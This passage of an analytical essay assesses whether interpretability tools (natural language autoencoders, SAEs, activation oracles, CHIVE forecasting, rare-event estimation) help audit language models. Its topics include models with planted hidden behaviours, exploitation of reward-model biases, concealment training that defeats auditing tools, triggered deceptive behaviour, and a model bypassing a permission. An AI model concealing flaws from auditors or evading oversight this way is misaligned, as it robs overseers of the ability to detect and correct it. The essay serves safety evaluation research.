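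Running each audit 160 times instead of 16 would barely help, so money for a larger version of this experiment would be better spent on adding new behaviours. Under the same 25-point assumption, researchers need about (2.8 × 25 / 10)² = 49 different behaviours for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point uplift.

### Natural language autoencoders

A white-box tool that *AuditBench* did not include has produced a better result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns an activation into a short text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.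 Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

error = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its explanation leads to a smaller reconstruction error. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They score an NLA by the share of variation in activations that it recovers, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score rose from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

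An activation oracle must be trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, whereas an NLA can be trained on activations alone. The question can also influence an oracle's answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because that is a plausible answer. An NLA receives no question, so if its output mentions Russian, that is better evidence that the model represents the user that way.

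Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic's four human teams had audited. This variant exploits 52 invented biases of reward models. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the earlier audit. To succeed, its report had to identify the root cause, which is that the target knows about these biases as a documented phenomenon and exploits them.

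In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. A successful agent typically got the target to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA explanations that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE revealed features for individual biases but not the idea connecting them.

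NLAs raised the success rate of agents that could search data from every stage of training. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, succeeded even more often, and NLAs didn't improve their results. The agents seem to have expected misbehaviour to come from later training, so when they had all the data they mostly searched the wrong part.

The result without training data is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can add something to an audit, because the agent couldn't get the answer from training documents. But the researchers had advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw would have to guess the layer or train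 NLAs on several layers.

The researchers also had to change the grading rules, which had given too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the new rules on 22 reports and then froze them. This seems reasonable, but a preregistration should settle this kind of choice.

### When an explanation is false

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation, for example, wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a rhyme about a hungry rabbit. Neither part of the training directly rewards truth, and the rate of checkable falsehoods stayed about the same throughout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby positions in the text.

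Those checks only work for claims about the text. If an NLA describes the target as planning to deceive someone, there is no known answer to compare that claim with. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

The researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a native speaker of the language it answered in. The researchers suspected bad training data and found English translations of foreign questions paired with answers still in the original language. The flaw is a useful example because nobody planted it, but people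 had already noticed it in the model's behaviour, so the NLA helped explain it rather than discover it.

NLAs are also too slow for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation.

### Why the two experiments point in different directions

The results differ mainly because the two experiments define success differently. An agent succeeds in *AuditBench* if it describes the planted behaviour, whereas in the NLA audit it has to find the cause behind many behaviours. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, so the NLA audit would also have shown little or no uplift by *AuditBench*'s standard. The two results are compatible if white-box tools help auditors more with explaining strange behaviour than with finding it.

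The comparison groups also differed. Scaffolded black-box tools performed best in AuditBench, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left them out of their main comparison, so an agent with thousands of generated prompts might have done better than 3%. Their audit also used only one target, so it doesn't show how much an NLA's uplift varies between flaws.

*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* reports an informal experiment in which a language model tried to identify the planted behaviours from NLA explanations alone. When it saw the explanations that reproduced the original activations least accurately, it was right about 40% of the time on models without concealment training, 31% after the milder kind and 0% after KTO. A judge who knew the answer still saw strong evidence in about 8% of cases after KTO. Choosing the explanations at random worked best overall, but the model's success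 rate still fell by 93% after KTO. The experiment suggests that concealment training can defeat this white-box tool too, but it doesn't show that an agent with an NLA would fail, because there were only five runs per model and no agent could follow up the clues.

### Objections to AuditBench

Optimists can say that Claude Haiku 4.5 was too weak an investigator. A small model may find a list of SAE features harder to use than a target's answers, so the comparison could be unfair even though every tool had the same investigator. *AuditBench* also suggests that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. But SAEs did not reliably help the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the NLA audit either. The target models are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment with a better agent, and both sides should prefer that to further argument.

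With ten guesses, an agent could also include "flattery" on every list and sometimes be right. Agents got the same number of guesses whichever tool they used, and allowing several is reasonable because Llama has odd habits of its own, which an agent may report before the planted one. But a list with nine wrong guesses would be of little use to a company deciding whether to release a model, and the benchmark has no models without a planted behaviour on which to count false alarms. A better version would add such models, score the agent's first guess separately, and check how often the ten guesses match a behaviour planted in some other model.

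The researchers used 12 of the target models to tune the steering strengths and the filters for the SAE and the logit lens, so the complaint that nobody had tuned the white-box tools is mostly wrong. The published results include those 12 models, one of which is the model on which the SAE raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8. If anything, this favours the tools. Future tools may still be much better. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two new methods on AuditBench. The white-box method isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. The black-box method amplifies differences between the word probabilities of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. Black-box tools will improve too, so optimists need white-box tools to improve faster.

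### How far audits should move each side

In the comments on the *AuditBench* announcement, one reader called the result a "meaningful negative update" for this use of interpretability. The concealment training had targeted black-box questioning, so the reader had expected white-box tools to hold up better, and they did not. Another commenter agreed but thought the result counted more against today's tools than against white-box methods in general, which researchers have barely explored.

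The table below applies the odds rule to the general claim that a model's internals reveal flaws that the best behavioural testing misses. The probabilities are illustrative judgements and don't come from any of the studies. The first four rows cover every possible result of an audit that compares white-box tools with the best black-box ones on many different flaws. The last row covers an audit without that comparison.

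| Result for the white-box tools | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Optimist, from 80% | Skeptic, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They beat the best black-box tools, even on models trained hard to conceal | 40% | 5% | 8 | 97% | 67% |
| They beat the best black-box tools only on easy models | 30% | 15% | 2 | 89% | 33% |
| They beat conversation but not the best black-box tools | 23% | 47% | 0.5 | 67% | 11% |
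| They add nothing, even to conversation | 7% | 33% | 0.2 | 44% | 5% |
| They help explain a flaw, but nobody tried the best black-box tools | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% | 27% |

The top ratio is only 8 because planted flaws may leave unnaturally clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* applies the same uplift measure to behaviours that nobody planted. Success on easy models alone gets only a 2, since clear traces are most likely in those models. A total failure gets 0.2 rather than a number closer to zero because better tools might still succeed.

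AuditBench belongs in the third row, based on its easiest models. Its ratio should be much lower than 0.5 for the narrower claim that today's white-box tools beat today's best black-box ones. The NLA audit and Anthropic's audit with human teams both belong in the last row, but they used the same target model, so together they should count as little more than one result. The sandbagging game had no second team for comparison, so its ratio should be close to 1.

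Multiplying 0.5 by 1.5 gives 0.75 for all four audits together. The optimist should therefore move from 80% to 75%, and the skeptic from 20% to 16%.

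## Predicting a model's response to inputs it has not yet been given

An audit tests whether investigators can find a flaw. Testing the half of claim (c) about prediction requires a different experiment, in which someone studies a model's internals and then forecasts how it will respond to new inputs. The forecasts can be about ordinary behaviour, so nobody has to plant a flaw that skeptics could call unrealistic.

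Forecasting a model's behaviour is a stricter test of an interpretability tool than explaining behaviour already seen, because the cause of known behaviour might be guessable without the tool. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), for example, helped researchers trace Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to faulty training data. *Would this change your answer?*, which Adam Karvonen and three colleagues published in August 2026, tested whether the tool was needed. They described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for its five best guesses. Opus 4.1's first guess was the faulty data in nine of its ten attempts. Opus 4.5 guessed it first in only three attempts, but included it in its first three guesses in six. For three other behaviours that NLAs had helped explain, each model named the cause in its first three guesses at least eight times out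 of ten.

When researchers explain behaviour they have already seen, a tool can get credit for an explanation that a good guesser could have produced from the behaviour alone. Researchers may also forget the explanations that led nowhere. A forecaster has to commit to a prediction before seeing the model's response, and wrong predictions count as much as correct ones.

### How to run the test

1. One team collects examples of the target model's behaviour and writes new inputs, usually by editing the original prompts. Some of the edits should be plausible ones that make no difference.
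2. The same team writes a yes/no question that anyone can answer by reading a single response, and decides how large a change counts.
3. A white-box forecaster examines the model's internals on the original inputs and gives a probability for each new one. An equally capable forecaster does the same after reading only the transcripts.
4. Both forecasters seal their probabilities, either by giving them to an outsider or by publishing a hash, which is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone edits it.
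5. The first team runs every new input many times and scores both forecasters.

Running each input many times matters because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a behaviour occurs half the time, a rate measured over 30 responses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so small changes are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

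### Two ways to score the forecasts

The Brier score from the sandbagging game works here too. Each p is a forecast, and each o is 1 if the behaviour changed and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

As before, lower is better.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a forecaster ranks the inputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that changed the behaviour got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

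Here is an invented example with four edits to a prompt:

| Edit | Did the behaviour change? | Forecast with internals | Forecast from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| C | No | 60% | 50% |
| D | No | 10% | 50% |

The white-box forecaster's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01)/4 = 0.185. The transcript reader's is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.205, which is slightly worse. AUROC compares each edit that changed the behaviour with each edit that didn't, which gives four pairs. The white-box forecaster ranks three of them correctly but puts B below C, so its AUROC is 0.75. The transcript reader ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

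Each forecaster wins on one score, so the two sides have to choose a score before they see the results. AUROC would stay the same if a forecaster divided every probability by ten, so it is suitable for testing whether a tool provides any useful signal. The Brier score is better for someone who has to act on the probabilities. Four edits are far too few to show that either forecaster is better.

### Predictions from internals that came true

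The best-known early cases involve images. In 2021, OpenAI described a neuron in its vision model CLIP that responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to the text "$$$". This suggested that adding dollar signs to a picture of something else could make the model classify it as a piggy bank, and OpenAI did this with a picture of a dog. Handwritten text in ordinary photographs often caused misclassifications too. *Dyslexify* (2025) later made CLIP more resistant to misleading text by switching off a circuit that processes text, which fits the original explanation.

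Apparently no one made a sealed prediction. The contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) give the order of events. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked. But someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have thought of writing on a photograph without looking at any neurons. The link between dollar signs and piggy banks is better evidence for interpretability because it is much harder to guess.

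*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) used a similar test on image classifiers. The researchers generated artificial patterns that pushed a classifier towards a wrong answer, looked for parts that resembled real objects, and pasted photographs of those objects into other images. Three earlier projects had also used interpretability tools to design such "copy/paste" attacks. But a person chooses which objects to try, so a few successes mean little unless the researchers also count the objects that failed.

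*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (January 2026) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, look back to the previous line break and help count the characters since then. The researchers found that in listings of code changes, some of these heads also look back to the string "@@". They predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary text would divert the heads from the line break and cause the model to misjudge the line's length. Both effects occurred when they inserted the string without changing the line's length.

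They then inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places. A line break usually remained the model's top prediction. Only a few strings, most of them related to code, disrupted it substantially, so a randomly chosen string would probably not have worked. Strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers don't mention recording their own prediction beforehand, and anyone could have found the effective strings by trying all 180, without examining the model's internals. Even so, the experiment is a good example of how knowing a mechanism can lead researchers to test for a strange failure that few people would have thought of.

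Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions about 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. In the training data, every correct string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every incorrect string failed both conditions. A network could therefore classify nearly all of these strings correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting, and only a new string such as "))((" would reveal which rule it had learned.

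Networks whose attention heads tracked nesting on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. Li and colleagues could also use attention patterns to predict which rule would be applied by networks they had left out of the analysis, which provides much of the evidence that a forecast sealed in advance would. Reading transcripts would have helped little with this prediction, because the networks behaved almost identically on familiar strings.

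But the prediction didn't depend on knowing the mechanism. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with the most common type of nesting head followed the nesting rule more often on new strings. The attention pattern that predicted that these networks would follow the rule had therefore made them follow it less often. A successful forecast shows that the internals contain useful information, but not that the forecaster knows what causes the behaviour.

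In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used interventions to find the internal causal variables with which a model solves a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two limits. They then changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and checked whether the model still computed those variables. On unfamiliar inputs, their best method predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an average AUROC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. However, the method requires running the model on the new input, so it is used to assess an answer that already exists. Huang and colleagues compared it with confidence scores and probes, but not with someone reading transcripts.

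### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?* makes the comparison with a transcript reader on behaviours that nobody planted. Its automated procedure, CHIVE ("Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits"), starts with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each prompt from each target model. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that identifies it. An agent then tests possible causes with roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling 30 new responses for each edit. A judge discards investigations whose experiments don't support the agent's explanation.

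One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake. The error rate was 93% when the function was presented without the rest of the script. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did only reduced it to 73%.

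The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15, and left out those in between. The claim about renaming the parameters would be true, and the one about adding the comment false. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had thought each edit worth testing. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained after the researchers removed those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't repeat.

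A forecasting agent then read each original transcript and gave the probability that the claim was true. Other forecasters could also call one white-box tool up to five times: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an activation oracle or an NLA. All three had helped in audits of fine-tuned models. The outcomes already existed, but the forecasters couldn't see them, so their forecasts were equivalent to sealed predictions.

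These are the AUROC scores for Gemma with forecasters from three companies:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the forecasters, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's forecasts significantly worse. The tools didn't help on the other main target model, Qwen3-8B, either. With 1,294 claims, an AUROC near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.012, so an improvement of 0.05 would very likely have been detected.

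The researchers also tried to improve the tools' results by varying the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call covered, but the uplift stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They had Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight, which produced no uplift. The tools also did not help when the researchers restored all 4,433 unfiltered claims or let Qwen3-8B reason before answering.

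### Why the tools did not help

NLA outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both, and the outputs rarely connected the two. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Checking every position in the text, not just those the forecaster had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

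Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript reader's forecasts raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly duplicated information a careful reader already had.

The tools also made forecasters more inclined to say that an edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Two examples from earlier runs illustrate this. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA outputs didn't mention that limitation, so the forecaster lowered its probability from 50% to 25% that a reminder about natural-language replies would change the recommendation. The recommendation didn't change. In the other, Gemma had invented a story about a television star's charity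 from a headline saying that he "gave the crew more than expected". The NLA outputs showed nothing notable at the word "crew", so the forecaster lowered its probability from 34% to 20% that replacing it with "fans" would matter, but that edit removed the charity story. Both times, the forecaster treated a gap in the NLA outputs as evidence that the edit would have no effect, which is unreliable because the NLA often leaves out the cause.

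This also helps explain why the same tools did better in audits, where investigators could look for the out-of-place traces that narrow training leaves. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so it stands out less.

### Which objections are fair

Optimists can object that the forecasters could only read activations, and couldn't steer the target model, switch off its components or trace its circuits. The researchers had a good reason to rule out interventions, because changing the activations can come close to running the edited prompt, which would reveal the answer. But the rule also excluded the methods that Huang and colleagues relied on, so the objection is fair.

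A variant could use different inputs for learning and testing. The white-box forecaster could intervene freely while the target explains twenty functions with misleading parameter names, then seal its forecasts of how the target will explain twenty new ones. A rival forecaster would get as many prompt edits on the first twenty as the white-box forecaster made interventions. Optimists might not win, because interventions can mislead too. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns in their networks, the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

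One experiment in the study counts slightly against another possible excuse, that the activations contain the answer but today's tools can't extract it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its own behaviour, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, and then repeated the experiment with the models' roles swapped. If a model could use private information about its own workings, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but neither had an advantage. Earlier work found such an advantage in a narrower setting, so better tools may still help.

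The objection that the target models were open-weight is weak on its own, since open weights give a white-box forecaster full access. Optimists can argue more convincingly that the models were small or the tools second-rate. The largest target in the tool comparison had 27 billion weights, probably far fewer than a leading model has. Anthropic could address this by repeating the test on a current Claude model with its best internal tools. Three of the study's four authors work there, and CHIVE's calls to Claude cost only about $3,300 for each set of evaluation data.

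The fairest objection is that the target models weren't hiding anything. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, includes a comment evidently written by Samuel Marks, who supervised the work. He calls CHIVE "a fair testbed" and the result "a negative update" on the tools, but says he never expected them to be most useful in this setting. He expects more from them where behavioural tests are hard to construct. For example, a model may refrain from harm because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and researchers may be unable to build a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion.

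This objection limits what CHIVE shows about concealed behaviour, but it is not evidence that the tools work there. Anthropic already uses them in such cases. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a system card's claim that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a different situation. Most such case studies also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. The researchers would treat causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like CHIVE.

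A variant that tests concealment would need a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. Both forecasters would study the model only on inputs without the trigger, then seal their forecasts for new inputs, some with the trigger. The black-box forecaster should be allowed to question the model as well as read its transcripts, or the comparison would unfairly favour the white-box forecaster. Because a red team would have to plant the behaviour, people could again dispute whether the test is realistic. To avoid that, researchers could build a few elaborate, realistic environments and ask forecasters who have seen only a simple test whether the model will behave equally well in them.

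## Predicting rare behaviours and the effects of training

In the CHIVE experiment, a forecaster who only read transcripts did as well as one who also had white-box tools. Transcripts are less useful when a behaviour is so rare that nobody has seen it yet, or when a developer wants to know what a training run will do to a model before paying for it. White-box methods have a better chance of helping in these cases because there is little or no relevant behaviour to observe.

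### What sampling can't show

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. If p is that rate, a tester who runs n conversations will see the behaviour at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million conversations, a tester who samples 100,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. If the behaviour is equally common in deployment, it would occur about a thousand times in every billion queries.

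A test that never finds the behaviour still gives an upper limit on its rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate, p, at which the tester would have had only a 5% chance of seeing nothing. For n conversations, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100,000 conversations without the behaviour, the limit is about 30 in a million, or thirty times the true rate in this example. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million such conversations, and the limit applies only to the kinds of conversation the tester sampled.

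Rare events also make useless estimates look accurate. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that always guessing zero gives a tiny squared error. If the true rate is p, that error is p², while an estimate from N samples has an expected squared error of about p/N. Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero until N exceeds 1/p. The Brier score has the same weakness, so researchers in this area usually score the ratio between the estimate and the true rate.

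### Searching for inputs or modelling activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four ways of estimating how often a model shows a rare behaviour. They used small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with one, two or four layers. The rare behaviour was choosing one particular token as the next output. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words.

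To get reference probabilities for checking the methods, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods search over inputs. They favour input tokens that push the model towards the rare output, then correct for having done so:

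estimate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the output occurs, 0 if not)

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, and q(x) is its probability under the biased choice. If the search makes an input 100,000 times more likely, a success on that input counts as only 1/100,000 of a success. One method adjusts each position separately. The other changes one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that work together.

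The other two methods model the activations, so they don't need to find an input that produces the output. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score, assumes that the shortfall follows a bell curve, and calculates how often it would reach zero. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a part containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This works only if the two parts vary independently.

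Both searches beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The searches also need the weights, to calculate how changing an input token would affect the model's scores, so the experiment compared two uses of white-box access rather than white-box with black-box methods. Neither use requires anyone to understand what the network is doing.

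Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the scrambling as random. Searching could also fail on a deceptive model that waits to misbehave until it sees a sign of deployment that testers can't find or reproduce.

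*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison of methods and got a different ranking. For the rarest tokens, the searches often return exactly zero, which the original score can't handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu used a score that allows zeros, and added a method that reaches the rare event in stages. This method starts with a population of artificial activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. If half survive each stage, thirty stages can reach a probability of about one in a billion.

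When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the staged method, because QLD's estimates tend to be too high. Anyone commissioning such a test should therefore decide in advance how much worse a false reassurance is than a false alarm.

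The new ranking is more favourable to methods that model activations, but the staged method must assume a shape for their distribution. On hexadecimal inputs, a poor assumption about the distribution's extremes led to some severe underestimates. The reference probabilities are also unreliable for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. A developer worried about a single token could simply filter it out.

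*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a more realistic danger, the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The method steers the model to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and corrects for the steering with the same kind of weighting. Parulekar and Liu report that it needs substantially fewer samples than plain sampling. This is a practical use of white-box access, but it doesn't require an explanation of the harmful answers, because the steering only has to make them more common.

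### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since adopted a more ambitious goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates that goal with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance, someone who knows from the network's structure that they are independent can multiply the chances to get 10⁻¹⁸ for a catastrophe. Estimating the three chances separately takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas finding the catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

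ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that knowledge of structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For any type of network, there should be a method that takes the weights and a suitable explanation of their structure, and estimates the network's average output. In the time needed to run N samples, its squared error should be no larger than

variance of the output / N

which is the expected error of sampling. The method must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose that a rough analysis predicts an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Without a structural reason to expect the same elsewhere, a mechanistic method counts only those 100 inputs and gives 100 divided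 by the number of possible inputs. This caution would be valuable with a deceptive model.

The explanation is meant for an algorithm and could be as long and unreadable as the network itself. ARC could therefore succeed at prediction without producing the human-readable account that most interpretability researchers want.

ARC's best results so far are on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the activations one layer at a time, without running any input through the network. It adds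 more complex statistics when greater accuracy is needed.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also estimated the probability of a rare event, in which an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have been less accurate than guessing that the probability was zero.

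With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm also often takes longer in practice, because nobody has optimized the code. More importantly, a random network has not learned any behaviour that could be hidden. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some of the complex statistics that the algorithm ignores can become important during training. The group has reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. The models in the group's *AlgZoo* collection have not yet been interpreted, although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters.

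*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying learned structure and using it in an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". It also expresses doubt that the finished weights will be enough, because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it. If that record proves necessary, an outside auditor who receives only the weights won't be able to use the method.

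### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A black-box forecaster can also estimate risks that haven't appeared yet. A query that usually gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of a specific harmful answer, so they didn't have to wait for the model to produce that answer.

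They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in a test. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method fits a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × [−log(−log p)] + b

The exponent of the riskiest query's risk therefore shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

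Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

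The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, and it needs some queries to come closer than others to causing a failure. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, every query without the password may have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and extrapolating from them won't reveal the danger. White-box estimates would be most valuable for such a model, but none of these experiments tested a model of this kind.

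Parulekar and Liu describe their approach as complementary to that of Jones and colleagues, and neither team compared the two. A direct comparison would give both methods the same models and computing budget, record their estimates, and then check them by running the models many times. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within about 20% takes roughly 25 million runs, which is feasible for a small model. Some of the models should have gradual risks that extrapolation can detect, and others should have a hidden trigger.

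### Forecasting what training will do

Developers often change a model's character by accident. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to delete files by force, which then gave malicious answers to general questions. Developers would like to predict such changes from the training data before training.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one possible tool. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. They prompt the model to show the trait in some answers and to suppress it in others, record the activations, and subtract the averages:

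v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

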